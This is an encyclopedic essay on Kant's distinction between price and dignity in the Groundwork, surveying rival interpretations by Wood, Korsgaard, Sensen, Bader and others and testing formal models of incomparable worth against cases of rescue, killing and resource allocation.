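# Kant's distinction between price and dignity and its rival interpretations

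## The passage on price and dignity, and the ideas around it

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) drew the distinction between price and dignity in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a short book in which he sought to find and establish the supreme principle of morality. For Kant, a thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, and dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. He held that human beings have dignity, as do any other rational beings there may be. His interpreters disagree about what dignity is, which feature of a person has it, and which choices it forbids.

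The central discussion takes up about two pages, 4:434 to 4:436. These numbers give the volume and page in the Academy edition, the standard German edition of Kant's works, which scholars cite whatever translation they use. The discussion comes late in the second of the book's three sections, and readers need a few ideas from the preceding pages to understand it.

### What Kant has argued by that point

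Kant opens the first section with the claim that nothing is good without limitation except a good will (4:393), meaning a will committed to doing its duty because it is duty. Intelligence, courage, money, health and even happiness are good only conditionally, since a bad person can put any of them to bad use. A scoundrel's coolness, for example, makes him more dangerous and more abominable in our eyes (4:394). The worth of a good will does not depend on its results. Even if bad luck kept it from accomplishing anything, Kant says, it would still shine "like a jewel". At 4:426, eight pages before the distinction between price and dignity, he says that an absolutely good will has "a worth raised above all price". He later uses almost the same phrase for dignity, which raises the question of whether people without a good will have dignity.

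Duty takes the form of a command for beings whose desires may conflict with it. Most commands are conditional, applying only if we want a particular end. A moral command applies whatever we want, and Kant calls it categorical. Its first version (4:421) requires us to act only on a maxim (a personal principle of action) that we could at the same time will as a universal law.

Such a command needs a ground that does not depend on people's desires. Kant argues that anything we merely want has worth only because we want it (4:428). If all worth were of that kind, no command could hold for everyone. So a categorical imperative requires something whose existence has absolute worth, an *end in itself*, and he asserts that the human being, like every rational being, is one. An ordinary end, such as a finished house, is something to bring about, whereas an end in itself already exists and we must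 respect it when we act. Kant later writes that we must think of it "only negatively", as something never to act against (4:437).

From this he draws the formula of humanity (4:429), which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, always at the same time as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means rational nature, not the biological species. Dean, in *The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself*, points out that Kant counted God as rational and thought there might be rational beings on other planets, while a patient in a permanent vegetative state lacks even minimal rationality. Interpreters also dispute which rational capacity matters. Formosa, in *Dignity and Respect*, lists theoretical, prudential and moral capacities as candidates, and adds that some interpreters may require a person to have realized the capacity fully.

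Kant applies the formula to four examples, two of perfect duties and two of imperfect ones. In one, a man who needs money borrows it by promising to repay it, knowing that he will not (4:422, 4:429). The lender cannot possibly agree to this, since the deception works only if he is unaware of it, so the borrower uses him merely as a means. The duty not to make such a promise is *perfect*, meaning that it forbids a definite act and "admits no exception in favor of inclination" (4:421). Inclination is Kant's word for desire that depends on feeling.

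The example of an *imperfect* duty concerns a man whose life is going well. He sees others in hardship, could easily help them, and decides that it is no business of his (4:423, 4:430). He uses nobody, and Kant concedes that humanity could survive if everyone lived like this. But treating people as ends also requires us to try, as far as we can, to further their ends. That duty sets a goal, the happiness of others, and leaves latitude in how far to pursue it. Formosa splits the formula of humanity along this line, deriving all the perfect duties from "never merely as a means" and all the imperfect ones from "always as an end". The split bears directly on dignity because a limit on what we may do to anyone can conflict with a demand that we help people when helping one person would harm another.

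Kant asks how a law could bind anyone unconditionally (4:432–433). If it came only from outside, people would obey it only for a reward or from fear of a threat, so the command would be conditional. He concludes that the moral law can bind a rational being only if that being's own will gives the law, and gives it as a law for everyone. He calls this *autonomy*. The *kingdom of ends* (4:433) is the community that such wills would form, "a systematic union of various rational beings through common laws". Its members make the laws and are also subject to them. Kant admits that it is only an ideal.

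### The two pages, sentence by sentence

Formosa observes that Kant introduces dignity only after he has set out autonomy and the kingdom of ends. This is true of the dignity of persons, but Kant uses the word earlier, for the dignity of moral concepts at 4:411 and the "inner dignity" of a command of duty at 4:425. He first applies it to the rational being at 4:434, "who obeys no law" except one that he also gives himself. Kant then states the distinction: "In the kingdom of ends everything has either a price or a dignity."

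The opening phrase restricts the claim. Bacin (2015), in *Kant's Idea of Human Dignity*, takes it to mean that the contrast arises only under moral laws, so dignity is not a natural property like height or strength. He finds the background in Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century theorist of natural law, who held that we evaluate persons by esteem and things by price. Pufendorf's esteem was still a measure for equating and ranking persons, whereas Kant calls dignity incomparable.

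Kant next says that something has a price if something else can replace it as its equivalent, and a dignity if it is "raised above all price and therefore admits of no equivalent." Price in this sense does not depend on money or a market. A lamp has a price even on a desert island if another lamp that gives the same light would do as well. Kant's "therefore" means that what has dignity lacks an equivalent because it is raised above all price.

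He then divides price in two, and a few lines later he gives examples of each kind of worth (4:434–435).

| Kind of worth | What it depends on | Kant's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | General human inclinations and needs | Skill and diligence in work |
| Fancy price (*Affektionspreis*) | Taste: a delight in the free play of our mental powers, without any need | Wit, lively imagination, humor |
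| Inner worth, or dignity | The principle on which a person acts | Fidelity in promises, benevolence from principle |

The "fancy" in "fancy price" refers to a person's taste, not to luxury. The German word corresponds to the Latin *pretium affectionis*, which Bacin traces to Pufendorf, and Allen Wood translates it as "affective price" in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. The category shows that by "no equivalent" Kant does not mean "irreplaceable" in the ordinary sense. A man may find nobody else nearly as funny as one friend, but the friend's jokes still have a price in Kant's sense, because their worth depends on the man's taste and would disappear if his taste changed.

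All the examples in the table are qualities of people, not whole persons. So a human being who has dignity also has features with a price, and an employer who replaces one skilled clerk with another has not, by that alone, treated anyone as a thing. The two examples of inner worth also match the two duties described above, since keeping promises is a perfect duty and benevolence an imperfect one. Kant adds that the benevolence must come from principle, not instinct. Earlier he had imagined a man whom grief has left without sympathy, but who still helps others because it is his duty (4:398).

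Kant holds that nothing can replace these qualities because their worth lies in the maxims behind them, even when the action fails, and not in their effects, "in the advantage and use they provide" (4:435). One thing can substitute for another only for some purpose. In the first section of the book, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price, even a child, because a good reputation is good for business (4:397). For a customer who only wants to pay the right amount, he is just as good as an honest shopkeeper. But his self-interest does not replace honesty, because the worth of honesty does not lie in customers paying the right amount.

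Kant then makes the strongest statement in the passage. He writes that our estimate of this cast of mind puts it "infinitely above all price", and that we cannot bring it into "comparison or competition" with price without, as it were, assaulting its holiness (4:435). Wood translates the second phrase as "computation or comparison". "Infinitely above" suggests a single scale on which dignity lies beyond any finite price, while the ban on comparison suggests that there is no common scale at all. On both readings, Kant is contrasting dignity with price, and he does not mention weighing one person's dignity against another's.

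Finally, Kant asks what entitles virtue to such high claims. He answers that virtue gives a rational being a share in making universal laws, and so makes that being fit for membership in a possible kingdom of ends, for which its own nature had already destined it. He then argues (4:436) that "nothing can have a worth other than that which the law determines for it." The lawgiving that determines all worth must for that very reason have a dignity, "an unconditional, incomparable worth", and respect is the only fitting attitude to it. Kant concludes that human beings, like all other rational beings, owe their dignity to their autonomy.

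### Three bearers of dignity, and several places to begin

Within two pages, Kant attributes dignity to morality, to "humanity insofar as it is capable of morality", and to the lawgiving itself. These are not obviously the same thing. A habitual liar, for example, is capable of morality but does not practice it. He has full dignity if dignity belongs to the capacity, but his claim to it is doubtful if it belongs to morality as people actually live it.

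The grammar does not settle the matter. Kumar (2021), in *Kant on the Ground of Human Dignity*, notes that Kant refers back to morality and humanity with a single pronoun, *dasjenige* ("that which"), which could plausibly stand for the two combined. He finds a similar ambiguity in the preceding sentence, where Kant calls morality "the condition" of being an end in itself. A necessary condition would leave room for humanity to contribute something of its own, but a sufficient condition might not. The ambiguity remains at 4:440, where Kant attributes dignity to a person "who fulfills all his duties" and, a few lines later, writes that the dignity of humanity consists in the capacity for universal lawgiving.

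Interpreters therefore build on different sentences. Those who take dignity to be a kind of value begin with the equation at 4:435, "an inner worth, that is, dignity", and read it together with the absolute worth of 4:428. They hold that this value explains why we must respect persons, but disagree about where it lies. In Kumar's survey, Christine Korsgaard and Allen Wood locate it in the capacity to set ends, while Henry Allison, Jens Timmermann and Barbara Herman locate it in the capacity for morality, which has the plainest support in the wording about humanity "capable of morality". Paul Guyer locates it in freedom, relying on a record of Kant's lectures. Dean emphasizes Kant's statement that morality is the condition of being an end in itself, and argues that only a being committed to acting on moral principles is one.

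In *Kant's Conception of Human Dignity*, Sensen takes the phrase "raised above" as his starting point. He argues that scholars have relied on a few passages, and that a survey of all Kant's uses of the word "dignity" leads to a different reading, in which dignity is sublimity, the highest elevation of one thing over something else. This is close to an older, Stoic use of the term. The sentence about the law determining all worth also supports his reading, since it seems to put the law before value. According to Kumar, Sensen holds that human beings have dignity because the moral law demands respect for them, not the other way round.

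Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, also denies that dignity is a value, but he argues from 4:437, where Kant describes an end that already exists. He reads Kant as holding that only states of affairs we are to bring about can have value. Persons exist before we act, so what they have must be a status that limits our action. Two other readings start from different passages. One emphasizes the words "in the kingdom of ends" and the ban on "comparison or competition", which make dignity look like a limit on what lawmakers in that kingdom may consider when they deliberate. The other emphasizes 4:438, where Kant describes dignity as a "prerogative" over all merely natural beings, a word that suggests high rank.

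Kumar concludes that no reading with a single foundation fits everything Kant wrote, and that the dignity of the moral law and the dignity of human beings support each other. He may well be right about the text, but his conclusion does not tell anyone how to choose in hard cases, where the readings disagree. All of them forbid selling a person's freedom for money, since money has a price. But when killing one person would save five, or a rescuer can reach either one person or several, there is dignity on both sides, and the two pages contain no rule for choosing. Formosa thinks that "no equivalent" already rules out adding dignity up, so that three persons do not have three times the dignity of one. Bader objects to the value reading that a value is normally commensurable with itself, in which case nothing stops us from trading some of it for more. The wording at 4:434 is compatible with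 either view, so it does not settle what we may not do to a being that "admits of no equivalent".

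## What "admits no equivalent" could rule out

Interpreters have found at least four different claims in the phrase "admits of no equivalent":

- *No price*: no amount of priced goods can replace a person.
- *No substitute*: one person cannot replace another.
- *No sum*: several persons together are not worth more than one.
- *No violation*: there are certain ways in which nobody may treat a person, whatever the sums.

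Something could be for sale without being replaceable, or the reverse. People can easily infer the other three from "no price" because money can buy an ordinary thing such as a pen, and another pen will do just as well.

"No price" and "no substitute" are different claims, and neither entails the other. Zagzebski (2001), in *The Uniqueness of Persons*, gives examples that separate them. A world with life in it may be infinitely better than a world without, even if a similar organism could replace any living thing with no loss of value. An original work of art may be irreplaceable without being very good.

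Having no price also does not entail that the worth of persons cannot be added together. In *Kantian Dignity and the Allocation of Scarce, Life-Saving Resources*, Kerstein (2024) describes a kind of worth he calls preeminent. If persons have it, no number of cats is worth as much as one person, but twenty persons may still be worth more than one. He contrasts this with the incomparable worth he finds in orthodox Kantianism, on which no set of persons has more or less worth than any other.

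Preeminent worth would not rule out killing one person to save twenty, so "no violation" does not follow from "no price" either. Kerstein reaches "no violation" by adding a separate ban on using people merely as means, which he gives priority over considerations of worth. Bader objects that a value can be traded for more of itself, and he quotes the political philosopher Robert Nozick, who remarked that if Kant had had a result in mind, he would have told us to "minimize the use of humanity simply as a means". That command would require using one person whenever this prevented five such uses. David Cummiskey's Kantian consequentialism relies on the difference between trading persons for things and trading them for one another.

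The last three claims are also independent of one another. A museum director may believe that no painting can replace another and still save five from a burning gallery rather than one. Someone may refuse to kill one person to save five, but still steer a lifeboat towards five people rather than one.

### The four test cases

The claims lead to different verdicts in the four cases below. In each, the agent knows what will happen, has no special tie to anyone involved, and has made no promises.

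*Exchange.* The agent can gain money or comfort, for himself or any number of other people, by taking an innocent person's life or freedom. Nobody else's life or freedom is at stake.

*Killing.* Five patients will die unless they receive transplants. A surgeon can save all five by killing a healthy person without her consent and using her organs.

In the *Rescue* case, from Bognar and Kerstein's *Saving Lives and Respecting Persons* (2010), one traffic accident has injured one person and another has injured five. All six will die without immediate help, and the rescuer can reach only one of the scenes. Tenenbaum's *Can't Kant Count?* (2023) calls the popular answer "The More the Merrier", the principle that one ought to save the larger group if the effort is small and no partiality or other moral consideration intervenes. Unlike the surgeon, the rescuer does not need anyone to die in order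 to save the others.

*Allocation.* Suppose a fixed budget can either pay for treatment that one human needs to live or go to a super-beneficiary, a being that turns resources into its own well-being far more efficiently than any human. The super-beneficiary will survive either way. The money would give the human 10 units of well-being or the super-beneficiary 10,000.

### Four formal models

The simplest way to put a person above every price is to give her infinite value. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, applies this idea to expected utility theory, the standard framework for risky choices, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If a headache counts as −1 and a death as minus infinity, a million headaches come to −1,000,000, which is still better than a death. But five deaths also come to minus infinity, so they are no worse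 than one. On this model the rescuer may drive to either scene, and the surgeon may kill the one or let the five die, and would do equally well by killing five people to save one.

Risk makes the problem worse, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite. Smith imagines a patient who will die if untreated and three drugs that would cure him but might cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously choose the last drug, but on this model all three are equally bad, and no better than leaving him to die. The model also implies that it is wrong to drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkiller if there is a one in a hundred million chance of killing someone on the way.

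Cantor's mathematics of infinite sets, which come in different sizes, does not help much. Walden (2023), in *Great Beyond All Comparison*, points out that Cantor's numbers make infinite worth perfectly comparable. Every person could have the smallest infinite value, which would make all persons equal, but someone who believed in "natural aristocrats" could assign them a larger one. Five times the smallest infinity is also still the smallest infinity, so a rescuer would still achieve nothing of greater value by saving five people instead of one. Walden himself argues that the prices of things could reach every size of infinity, and that a person, being worth at least as much as any thing, therefore cannot be placed on the scale at all. This takes an extra premise about how high prices can go, which he supports with imaginary valuers, such as a man who prizes mathematical sets in proportion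 to their size. Anyone who doubts that prizing something in this way can give it infinite worth need not accept the conclusion.

Something can have "no price" even if its value is finite. Smith mentions a scheme in which one headache counts as −1, a second adds −½, a third −¼, and so on. The total never reaches −2, so a death that counts as −2 is worse than any number of headaches. The drawback is that one sufferer's headache then matters less than another's.

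Strict priority handles numbers better. It gives every outcome a pair of values, one for persons and one for welfare. We compare persons first and look at welfare only if persons are tied, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. Smith assigns a death (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). A million headaches, at (0, −1,000,000), are still better than one death, but five deaths, at (−5, 0), are now worse than one. So the rescuer must go to the five, and the surgeon must kill for the same reason. In the allocation case, saving the human yields (0, 10) and funding the super-beneficiary yields (−1, 10,000), so the human gets the money.

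The doctor's problem disappears too, since (−0.00000001, 0) is the best of the three results, but the driver's problem remains. The trip to the pharmacy has the value (−0.00000001, 0) and the friend's headache (0, −1), so the friend has to put up with the headache, as would any number of friends. A natural repair is to ignore risks below some threshold. *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Bjorndahl, London and Zollman, 2017) proposes a notion of "morally insignificant risk" to let Kantians make everyday decisions without giving up the distinction between persons and things.

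A rule that discards every outcome below a probability threshold could discard all the possible outcomes. Suppose someone takes a painkiller for a friend from an enormous pile that contains one poisoned pill. Each pill, including the poisoned one, has the same tiny chance of being picked, so the chance of every outcome could fall below the threshold. Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, rather than by its probability.

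Strict priority has another awkward consequence, even without risk. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or Bea, and saving Bea would cost 100 dollars more. Either way one person is saved, so the model ranks the options by welfare, and Ann is saved because saving her costs less. Kerstein has a condition that blocks this. He imagines that every species has unconditional, preeminent worth and that we can save only one of two plants, one of which yields a blue pigment. Saving that plant straightaway for the sake of the pigment would not honor the worth of the other, because without the pigment we would presumably have given each an equal chance.

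Incomparability blocks it without any extra condition. If saving Ann and saving Bea were equally good, adding a small benefit to one side would make that side better, but if they were incomparable, it would not. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) treats this insensitivity to small improvements as a defining feature of incomparability, as opposed to equality. The paper also argues that several plausible principles together rule out incomparability in how good lives are for the people who live them. A Kantian can accept that result, because a person's worth in Kant's sense is not a measure of how well her life goes.

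On this model, neither the one nor the five have greater worth, so it does not rank the options in the rescue case. Taken literally, it also gives a rescuer who could save all six no more reason to do so than to save only five, so its defenders have to add that saving an extra person is better when nobody loses by it. In the killing case, if lives are incomparable, the surgeon cannot justify killing one person by claiming that five lives are worth more than one. This prohibits the killing only if killing always needs such a justification.

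The exchange case depends on how far the incomparability extends. If persons are incomparable with money as well, then refusing to sell someone is not better than selling her. The sale is wrong on this model only if persons rank above things but are unranked among themselves. Zagzebski thinks no single kind of value could meet both conditions. She argues that whatever has infinite value is equal to other things of infinite value, while an irreplaceable thing is not comparable with anything. Her argument works against infinite value, but a partial ranking can consistently place every person above every thing and no person above, below or level with another.

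Arthur Schopenhauer had a more radical objection. He argued that "absolute worth" is a contradiction in terms because all worth consists either in how a thing compares with others or in its use to someone. *Dignity at the Limit*, an essay on whether worth can lack a common measure, counts this objection among the strongest.

The remaining model avoids the objection because it assigns persons no magnitude. On this model, "admits of no equivalent" expresses a rule of conduct, for example that nobody may use a person merely as a means. The agent checks each option against the rule without adding up values. Selling someone or killing her for her organs breaks the rule. Driving to one accident and not the other doesn't break it, and Kerstein argues that denying someone a scarce resource is not a way of using him. Deciding the rescue or allocation cases therefore also requires a principle about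 whom to help.

The table summarizes the verdicts. Incomparability here means the version that ranks persons above things, and the first three rows treat well-being as a good with a price, no matter who enjoys it.

| Model | Exchange | Killing | Rescue | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite value | Refuse | Either is permissible | Either is permissible | Save the human |
| Strict priority | Refuse | Kill the one | Save the five | Save the human |
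| Incomparability | Refuse | No ranking | No ranking | Save the human |
| Rule of conduct | Forbidden | Forbidden | No verdict | No verdict |

Adding that all persons have equal worth does not settle the rescue case. Bognar and Kerstein find that equal worth seems compatible with tossing a coin, with holding a lottery that gives the group of five a five-in-six chance, and with saving the five.

The verdicts on allocation hold only because the human's life is at stake. If the human would live anyway and the money would only make someone more comfortable, the comparison under strict priority is between (0, 10) and (0, 10,000), and the super-beneficiary gets everything. The super-beneficiary also gets everything if it has dignity too and both would die without the money, because one life is then at stake on each side and well-being breaks the tie.

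### What Kant's wording supports

"No price" has direct support, since Kant sets dignity against price both at 4:434 and in the ban on comparison at 4:435.

The case for "no substitute" is weaker, though better than it looks. Kant's definition of price does not require the "something else" that serves as an equivalent to be a thing. If another person could replace Ann as her equivalent, Ann would have a price, which Kant denies. This also answers Zagzebski, who accuses him of wrongly inferring irreplaceability from infinite value. If having a price means having an equivalent, it follows that whatever is above all price has no equivalent. But at 4:435 Kant attributes dignity to "morality and humanity", not to individuals by name, and Ann and Bea both have humanity. An interpreter needs a further argument to get from the irreplaceability of humanity to the irreplaceability of Ann.

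The "no sum" reading has the least support. If something has no equivalent, nothing equals it, but something might still outweigh it. Five persons might outweigh one even if no person were the equivalent of another. At 4:436, Kant uses the phrase "incomparable worth" for the lawgiving that determines all worth, and he does not say there that persons are incomparable with one another.

The "no violation" reading has strong support, but mostly from other passages. At 4:428 Kant says that persons limit all arbitrary choice, and that each is an end "such that no other end can be set in place of it" with the person serving merely as a means to that other end. "No other end" covers the survival of five patients as well as money, so the sentence applies directly to the surgeon. At 4:431 he calls humanity, as an end in itself, the "supreme limiting condition" of everyone's freedom of action. He links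 these statements to dignity at 4:435, where he says that the only condition under which something can be an end in itself has dignity. He does not say there whether the worth of persons explains the limit on what we may do to them, or whether that worth consists in being such a limit.

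## Dignity as the absolute value of rational nature

Allen Wood believes that the worth of persons explains the limit on what we may do to them. In *Kant's Ethical Thought* (1999), he argued that Kantian ethics rests on the dignity of rational nature. His *Kantian Ethics* (2008) describes the rational nature in a person as the fundamentally valuable thing in the universe, on which everything else of objective value depends in some way. Happiness, for example, is worth pursuing because it is the happiness of beings who have this worth.

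Wood is a realist about dignity. In "End in Itself and Dignity" (in *Kant's Concept of Dignity*, edited by Kato and Schönrich, 2020), he writes that rational beings have dignity essentially and that nobody, not even God, confers it on them. A society that treats some people as worthless is therefore mistaken about them, however firmly its members agree.

In the essay, Wood also distinguishes having dignity from being an end in itself. Kant sometimes uses "humanity" narrowly, for the capacity to set ends and combine them into an idea of one's own happiness, and "personality" for the capacity to give oneself the moral law and obey it. Wood holds that humanity in this narrow sense is the end in itself because of the dignity of personality. He thinks that any being with one capacity has the other, so the distinction affects what we owe such beings but not which beings count. We respect a person's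 humanity by letting her live by her own choices and by helping her with her permissible ends. We respect her dignity by giving her a share in deciding what morality demands of everyone. Wood cites his *Formulas of the Moral Law* (2017) and the two earlier books for the same view of humanity.

### Respecting a value and promoting it

Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible, while respecting it means letting it govern how one acts towards whatever has it. The two can conflict. In Wood's example, being tolerant may require us to let someone preach intolerance, even if silencing him would leave more tolerance in the world. Wood thinks we should promote some objective values, and exemplify, appreciate, honor or simply not violate others.

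Rational nature calls for respect in this sense because it is not a result that anyone could bring about. Suppose a woman drives her neighbor to the hospital. She wants the result of getting him there in time, but she wants it for his sake, so he is also an end of her action, even though he existed before she acted. Wood considers it a plain philosophical error to think that only results can be ends. Acting for the neighbor's sake also differs from acting to keep him alive, since his staying alive is another result. Wood concludes that the worth of rational nature does not make all human life sacred. In his view, people in terrible situations may have to give up their lives to live up to their dignity, and moral rules based on that dignity may sometimes require killing.

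Wood writes that what has dignity has a value we may not rationally trade away or sacrifice, "not even for something else that has dignity", and he cites 4:434. We therefore may not give up one person to keep several, as we could if we had to promote rational nature. Wood repeats the claim in his essay in Kato and Schönrich, where he also rejects the idea that dignity is an incomparably high value to enter into our calculations, because that would turn dignity into a price, perhaps an infinite one, and make nonsense of the calculations. For Wood, to respect someone's dignity is to treat her as a fellow deliberator, one of those who do any calculating that is to be done. He even finds talk of human "equality" misleading, because it suggests that somebody is assigning the same amount of value to each person.

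At 4:434, Kant does not mention exchanging one bearer of dignity for another, so Wood needs an argument that such exchanges are ruled out. He bases it on the phrase "inner worth" at 4:435. In Kant's technical vocabulary, "inner" means "in relation to itself", so an inner worth has no standard outside itself, and Wood infers that we cannot compare it with anything or exchange it for anything. The inference is doubtful, because a stone has its mass whatever other stones there are, yet two such stones have twice the mass of one. Wood's remark about fellow deliberators gives him better support, since people who take part in a decision are not just quantities for the others to add up. But this relies more on the picture of lawmakers in a kingdom of ends than on the idea of a value.

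Wood also infers that respecting one person's dignity can never ultimately conflict with respecting another's. If Wood is right, a rescuer who can reach only one of two accidents can leave the people at the other to die without failing to respect them.

### How conduct expresses respect

Knowing that persons have absolute worth does not tell us which acts respect it. Wood's answer is that conduct has a meaning. What we do to people expresses a view of their worth, much as a gesture can be an insult, and moral duties are interpretations of what different kinds of conduct express. An argument for a particular duty, such as the duty not to borrow money on a false promise, therefore needs a middle premise:

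1. We must always treat rational nature as an end in itself.
2. Someone who makes a promise that he means to break fails to treat the lender's rational nature in this way.
3. So we must not make such promises.

Wood thinks it is clear enough that the false promise has this meaning, but he denies that anyone could deduce it from the principle and the facts about deceit. Even once we have arrived at a duty, it does not settle every case. Kant does not state the conditions under which the duty not to commit suicide applies, for instance (4:429), so we need judgment to apply it.

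The words "never merely as a means" do not supply the missing premise. Wood's example is Ashley Wilkes, the genteel slave owner in *Gone with the Wind*. Wood argues that because Wilkes cares about his slaves' welfare, he does not treat them merely as means, but he still fails monstrously to treat them as ends in themselves. This raises some doubt about Formosa's derivation of all perfect duties from the ban on mere use, since the duty not to own people is surely a perfect one. But in *Kantian Ethics, Dignity and Perfection*, Formosa holds that we treat people merely as means if they could not possibly consent to how we treat them. By that test, Wilkes does use his slaves merely as means, even though he cares about them.

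Since the middle premises are interpretations, people can get them wrong and later correct them. Kant ranked the races and thought women unsuited to full adult standing in public life. Wood argues that such opinions offend us because they demean human dignity, so we can use Kant's own principle to correct them. But people who agree about the worth of persons can still disagree about whether an act affronts it. Wood admits that those in power have often interpreted dignity to suit themselves.

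### The regress argument

Christine Korsgaard finds an argument for the absolute worth of rational nature in 4:428–429. It starts from the ends we choose every day and works back to the condition of their goodness, which is why philosophers call it a regress:

1. When we rationally choose an end, we treat it as good.
2. The goodness of such an end has a condition. A holiday, for example, is not good whatever anyone thinks of it.
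3. The condition is our rational choice. The holiday is good because a rational being has chosen it.
4. Whatever is the condition of all other goodness must itself be good unconditionally. So in choosing ends we must regard our own rational nature as having unconditional value.
5. Every other rational being can reason in the same way, so we must attribute the same value to them.

In the short version of Korsgaard's argument, which Ridge quotes in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, Kant noticed that we consider things important because they matter to us, and he inferred that we must consider ourselves important too.

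The most familiar objection, which Rae Langton has pressed, is that the fourth premise does not follow from the third, because a source of value need not have value itself, just as a registrar can marry two people without being married. Even if our choices make things good, we need a further argument to show that we are good, let alone good unconditionally.

Wood rejects the third premise. In his view, we choose things because there is already a reason to choose them. A man with a toothache needs a dentist before he decides to see one, and his decision does not make the dentist able to help. Choices can change what others should do. If someone decides to develop one talent and not another, her friends have a new reason to help her develop it, but she could rationally choose it only because it was already worth developing. Wood calls the idea that choice alone could confer objective value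 nonsense, and he also rejects Korsgaard's suggestion that rational beings confer on themselves the worth of ends in themselves.

Wood's own version of the argument begins with what we accept when we set an end. Someone who sets out to learn Greek accepts that she ought to practice the verbs, even on an evening when she does not feel like it. She therefore regards the practice as good in Kant's sense, meaning that reason requires it independently of inclination (4:413–414), and she must regard learning Greek as good as well. In making these judgments, she treats her own reason as an authority on what is good, which Wood argues is a way of esteeming it. She esteems it as the capacity by which she can think of anything as good at all, not just as something she wants or finds useful, so she must esteem it as unconditionally good. The same reasoning applies to every being that can set ends, clever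 or stupid, good or wicked, so all of them must count as ends in themselves.

Kant calls the extension to everyone else a "postulate" and promises grounds for it in the last section of the *Groundwork* (4:429). Wood conjectures that Kant is provisionally postulating that we have a rational ground for regarding ourselves in this way at all, and that freedom of the will later provides that ground.

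Wood takes Kant's claim to be about what a person must presuppose in acting, whether or not she realizes it, so he thinks it applies even to someone in despair who says that her existence has no worth. He accepts that this does not prove that rational beings are ends in themselves. Someone could avoid the conclusion by regarding her choices as mechanical processes, or by regarding goodness as something that she passively perceives and that moves her without any judgment of her own. Wood claims only that his interpretation of choice is more natural than these. He compares the argument to John Stuart Mill's case for the value of happiness, which also appeals to what people already acknowledge in theory and practice, and he thinks that no argument about ultimate value can do more.

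The inference from authority to worth remains the weak point. A sailor may rely on a compass as his only authority on direction and still value it just for its use. Korsgaard could answer that choosers make things good, whereas a compass only detects where north is. Wood cannot give this answer, because he thinks the reasons exist before we choose. His account of choice is more plausible, but it makes the worth of the chooser harder to establish.

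Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that the passage at 4:428 contains a regress and reads it as a survey of candidates for an objective end. He thinks Kant was wise not to hold that people are special because they confer value on what they choose. He also accuses Korsgaard of blurring Kant's distinction between moral and nonmoral goodness. The goodness of a holiday is nonmoral, and it is not obvious why its source should have a worth that can ground moral duties.

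Bader adds that a regress would lead to happiness or the good will rather than to humanity. We arrive at happiness if we ask what makes a useful thing valuable, and at the good will if we look for the condition of something conditionally good, since Kant regards the good will as the condition of every other good.

### The argument by elimination

On the rival reading, Kant supposes that there is a categorical imperative, infers that something must be an end in itself, and rules out every candidate but one. The usual list has four candidates: the objects of our inclinations, the inclinations themselves, beings without reason, and rational beings. The objects have worth only because we want them. Kant dismisses the inclinations with the remark that every rational being must wish to be wholly free of them. Beings without reason are things, and we may use them as means, which leaves rational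 beings, or persons, as the only remaining candidate.

Wood thinks that Kant overstates his case against inclinations, since Kant later says that it would be wrong to wish to be rid of the natural ones (*Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, 6:57–58). The argument needs only the milder claim that no inclination has absolute worth. Bader thinks that Kant never treats inclinations as a candidate for absolute worth. On this reading, Kant mentions them to explain why their objects have merely conditional worth, because the objects derive their worth from inclinations, which have no absolute worth themselves. This explains why Kant's next sentence begins with "thus" and draws a conclusion only about the objects. The Feyerabend lectures, notes from a course on natural law that Kant gave in 1784, support Bader here, since they contain a similar argument with just three candidates: inanimate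 things, animals and human beings.

The argument by elimination works only if its list of candidates is complete. Samuel Kerstein, whom Bader quotes, asks whether Kant might have overlooked a candidate, such as the state of affairs in which all rational beings are happy. Bader answers that an end in itself must already exist, which rules out any state of affairs we have yet to bring about. Existing things are either inanimate or animate, and animate things either lack reason or have it, so the three candidates cover everything. Even so, the argument proves only that ends in themselves are found among rational beings, not that every rational being is one.

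Kerstein also questions the starting point, asking why a principle could not bind us unconditionally even if nothing were unconditionally good. Wood holds that there must be a reason to obey a categorical imperative, and that if this reason cannot be a result we want, it must be the worth of something that already exists. But in the first section of the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a person who acts out of respect for the law itself (4:400), and it takes an argument to show that this is not reason enough.

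Wood can keep both arguments because he treats the elimination as a preliminary and takes Kant's main argument to begin at 4:429, with the claim that human beings necessarily represent their own existence as an end in itself. His case therefore depends on his account of what we presuppose when we set ends, and is subject to that account's limits.

Other defenders of absolute worth explain it differently. Paul Guyer takes freedom to be the fundamental value and the moral law to be the rule by which free beings preserve and extend it. Formosa reverses Wood's order of explanation, arguing that the formula of humanity is a principle of our own practical reason and that we have absolute worth because this principle requires us to treat one another as having it. He describes dignity as both a value and a rank, and thinks we should defer to people's authority over their own lives and promote their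 rational capacities.

### Bader's objections

Bader thinks all such readings are wrong to treat dignity as a kind of value. One of his reasons is the opening claim of the *Groundwork*, that only a good will is good without limitation. If absolute worth is unconditional goodness and humanity has it, then that claim is false unless humanity is the same thing as a good will. But every rational being has humanity, and some have a bad will. Dean identifies humanity with a good will and so restricts it to those who have one. Wood can reply instead that Kant is making two different judgments. Even people who misuse their reason must esteem themselves as rational beings, which is different from thinking themselves good. On this view, a good will is the only unconditionally good way of using a capacity whose worth does not depend on how it is used. This position is consistent, but Kant's wording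 makes it harder to defend, because he uses "absolute worth" for both the will (4:394) and the end in itself (4:428).

Bader also appeals to the theory of the good in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where to be good is to be an object of practical reason, something that reason directs us to bring about. He finds only two such objects that are good in themselves, the agent's own happiness and the agent's own good will. Both are states of affairs, and no one can bring about another person's good will. Humanity, by contrast, already exists, and everyone must respect it in everyone, so calling it good would be a category mistake. Bader thinks this explains why Kant considers neither happiness nor the good will when he looks for an end in itself at 4:428. If Kant had been looking for something good in itself, he would hardly have left out the only two things he considered good in themselves.

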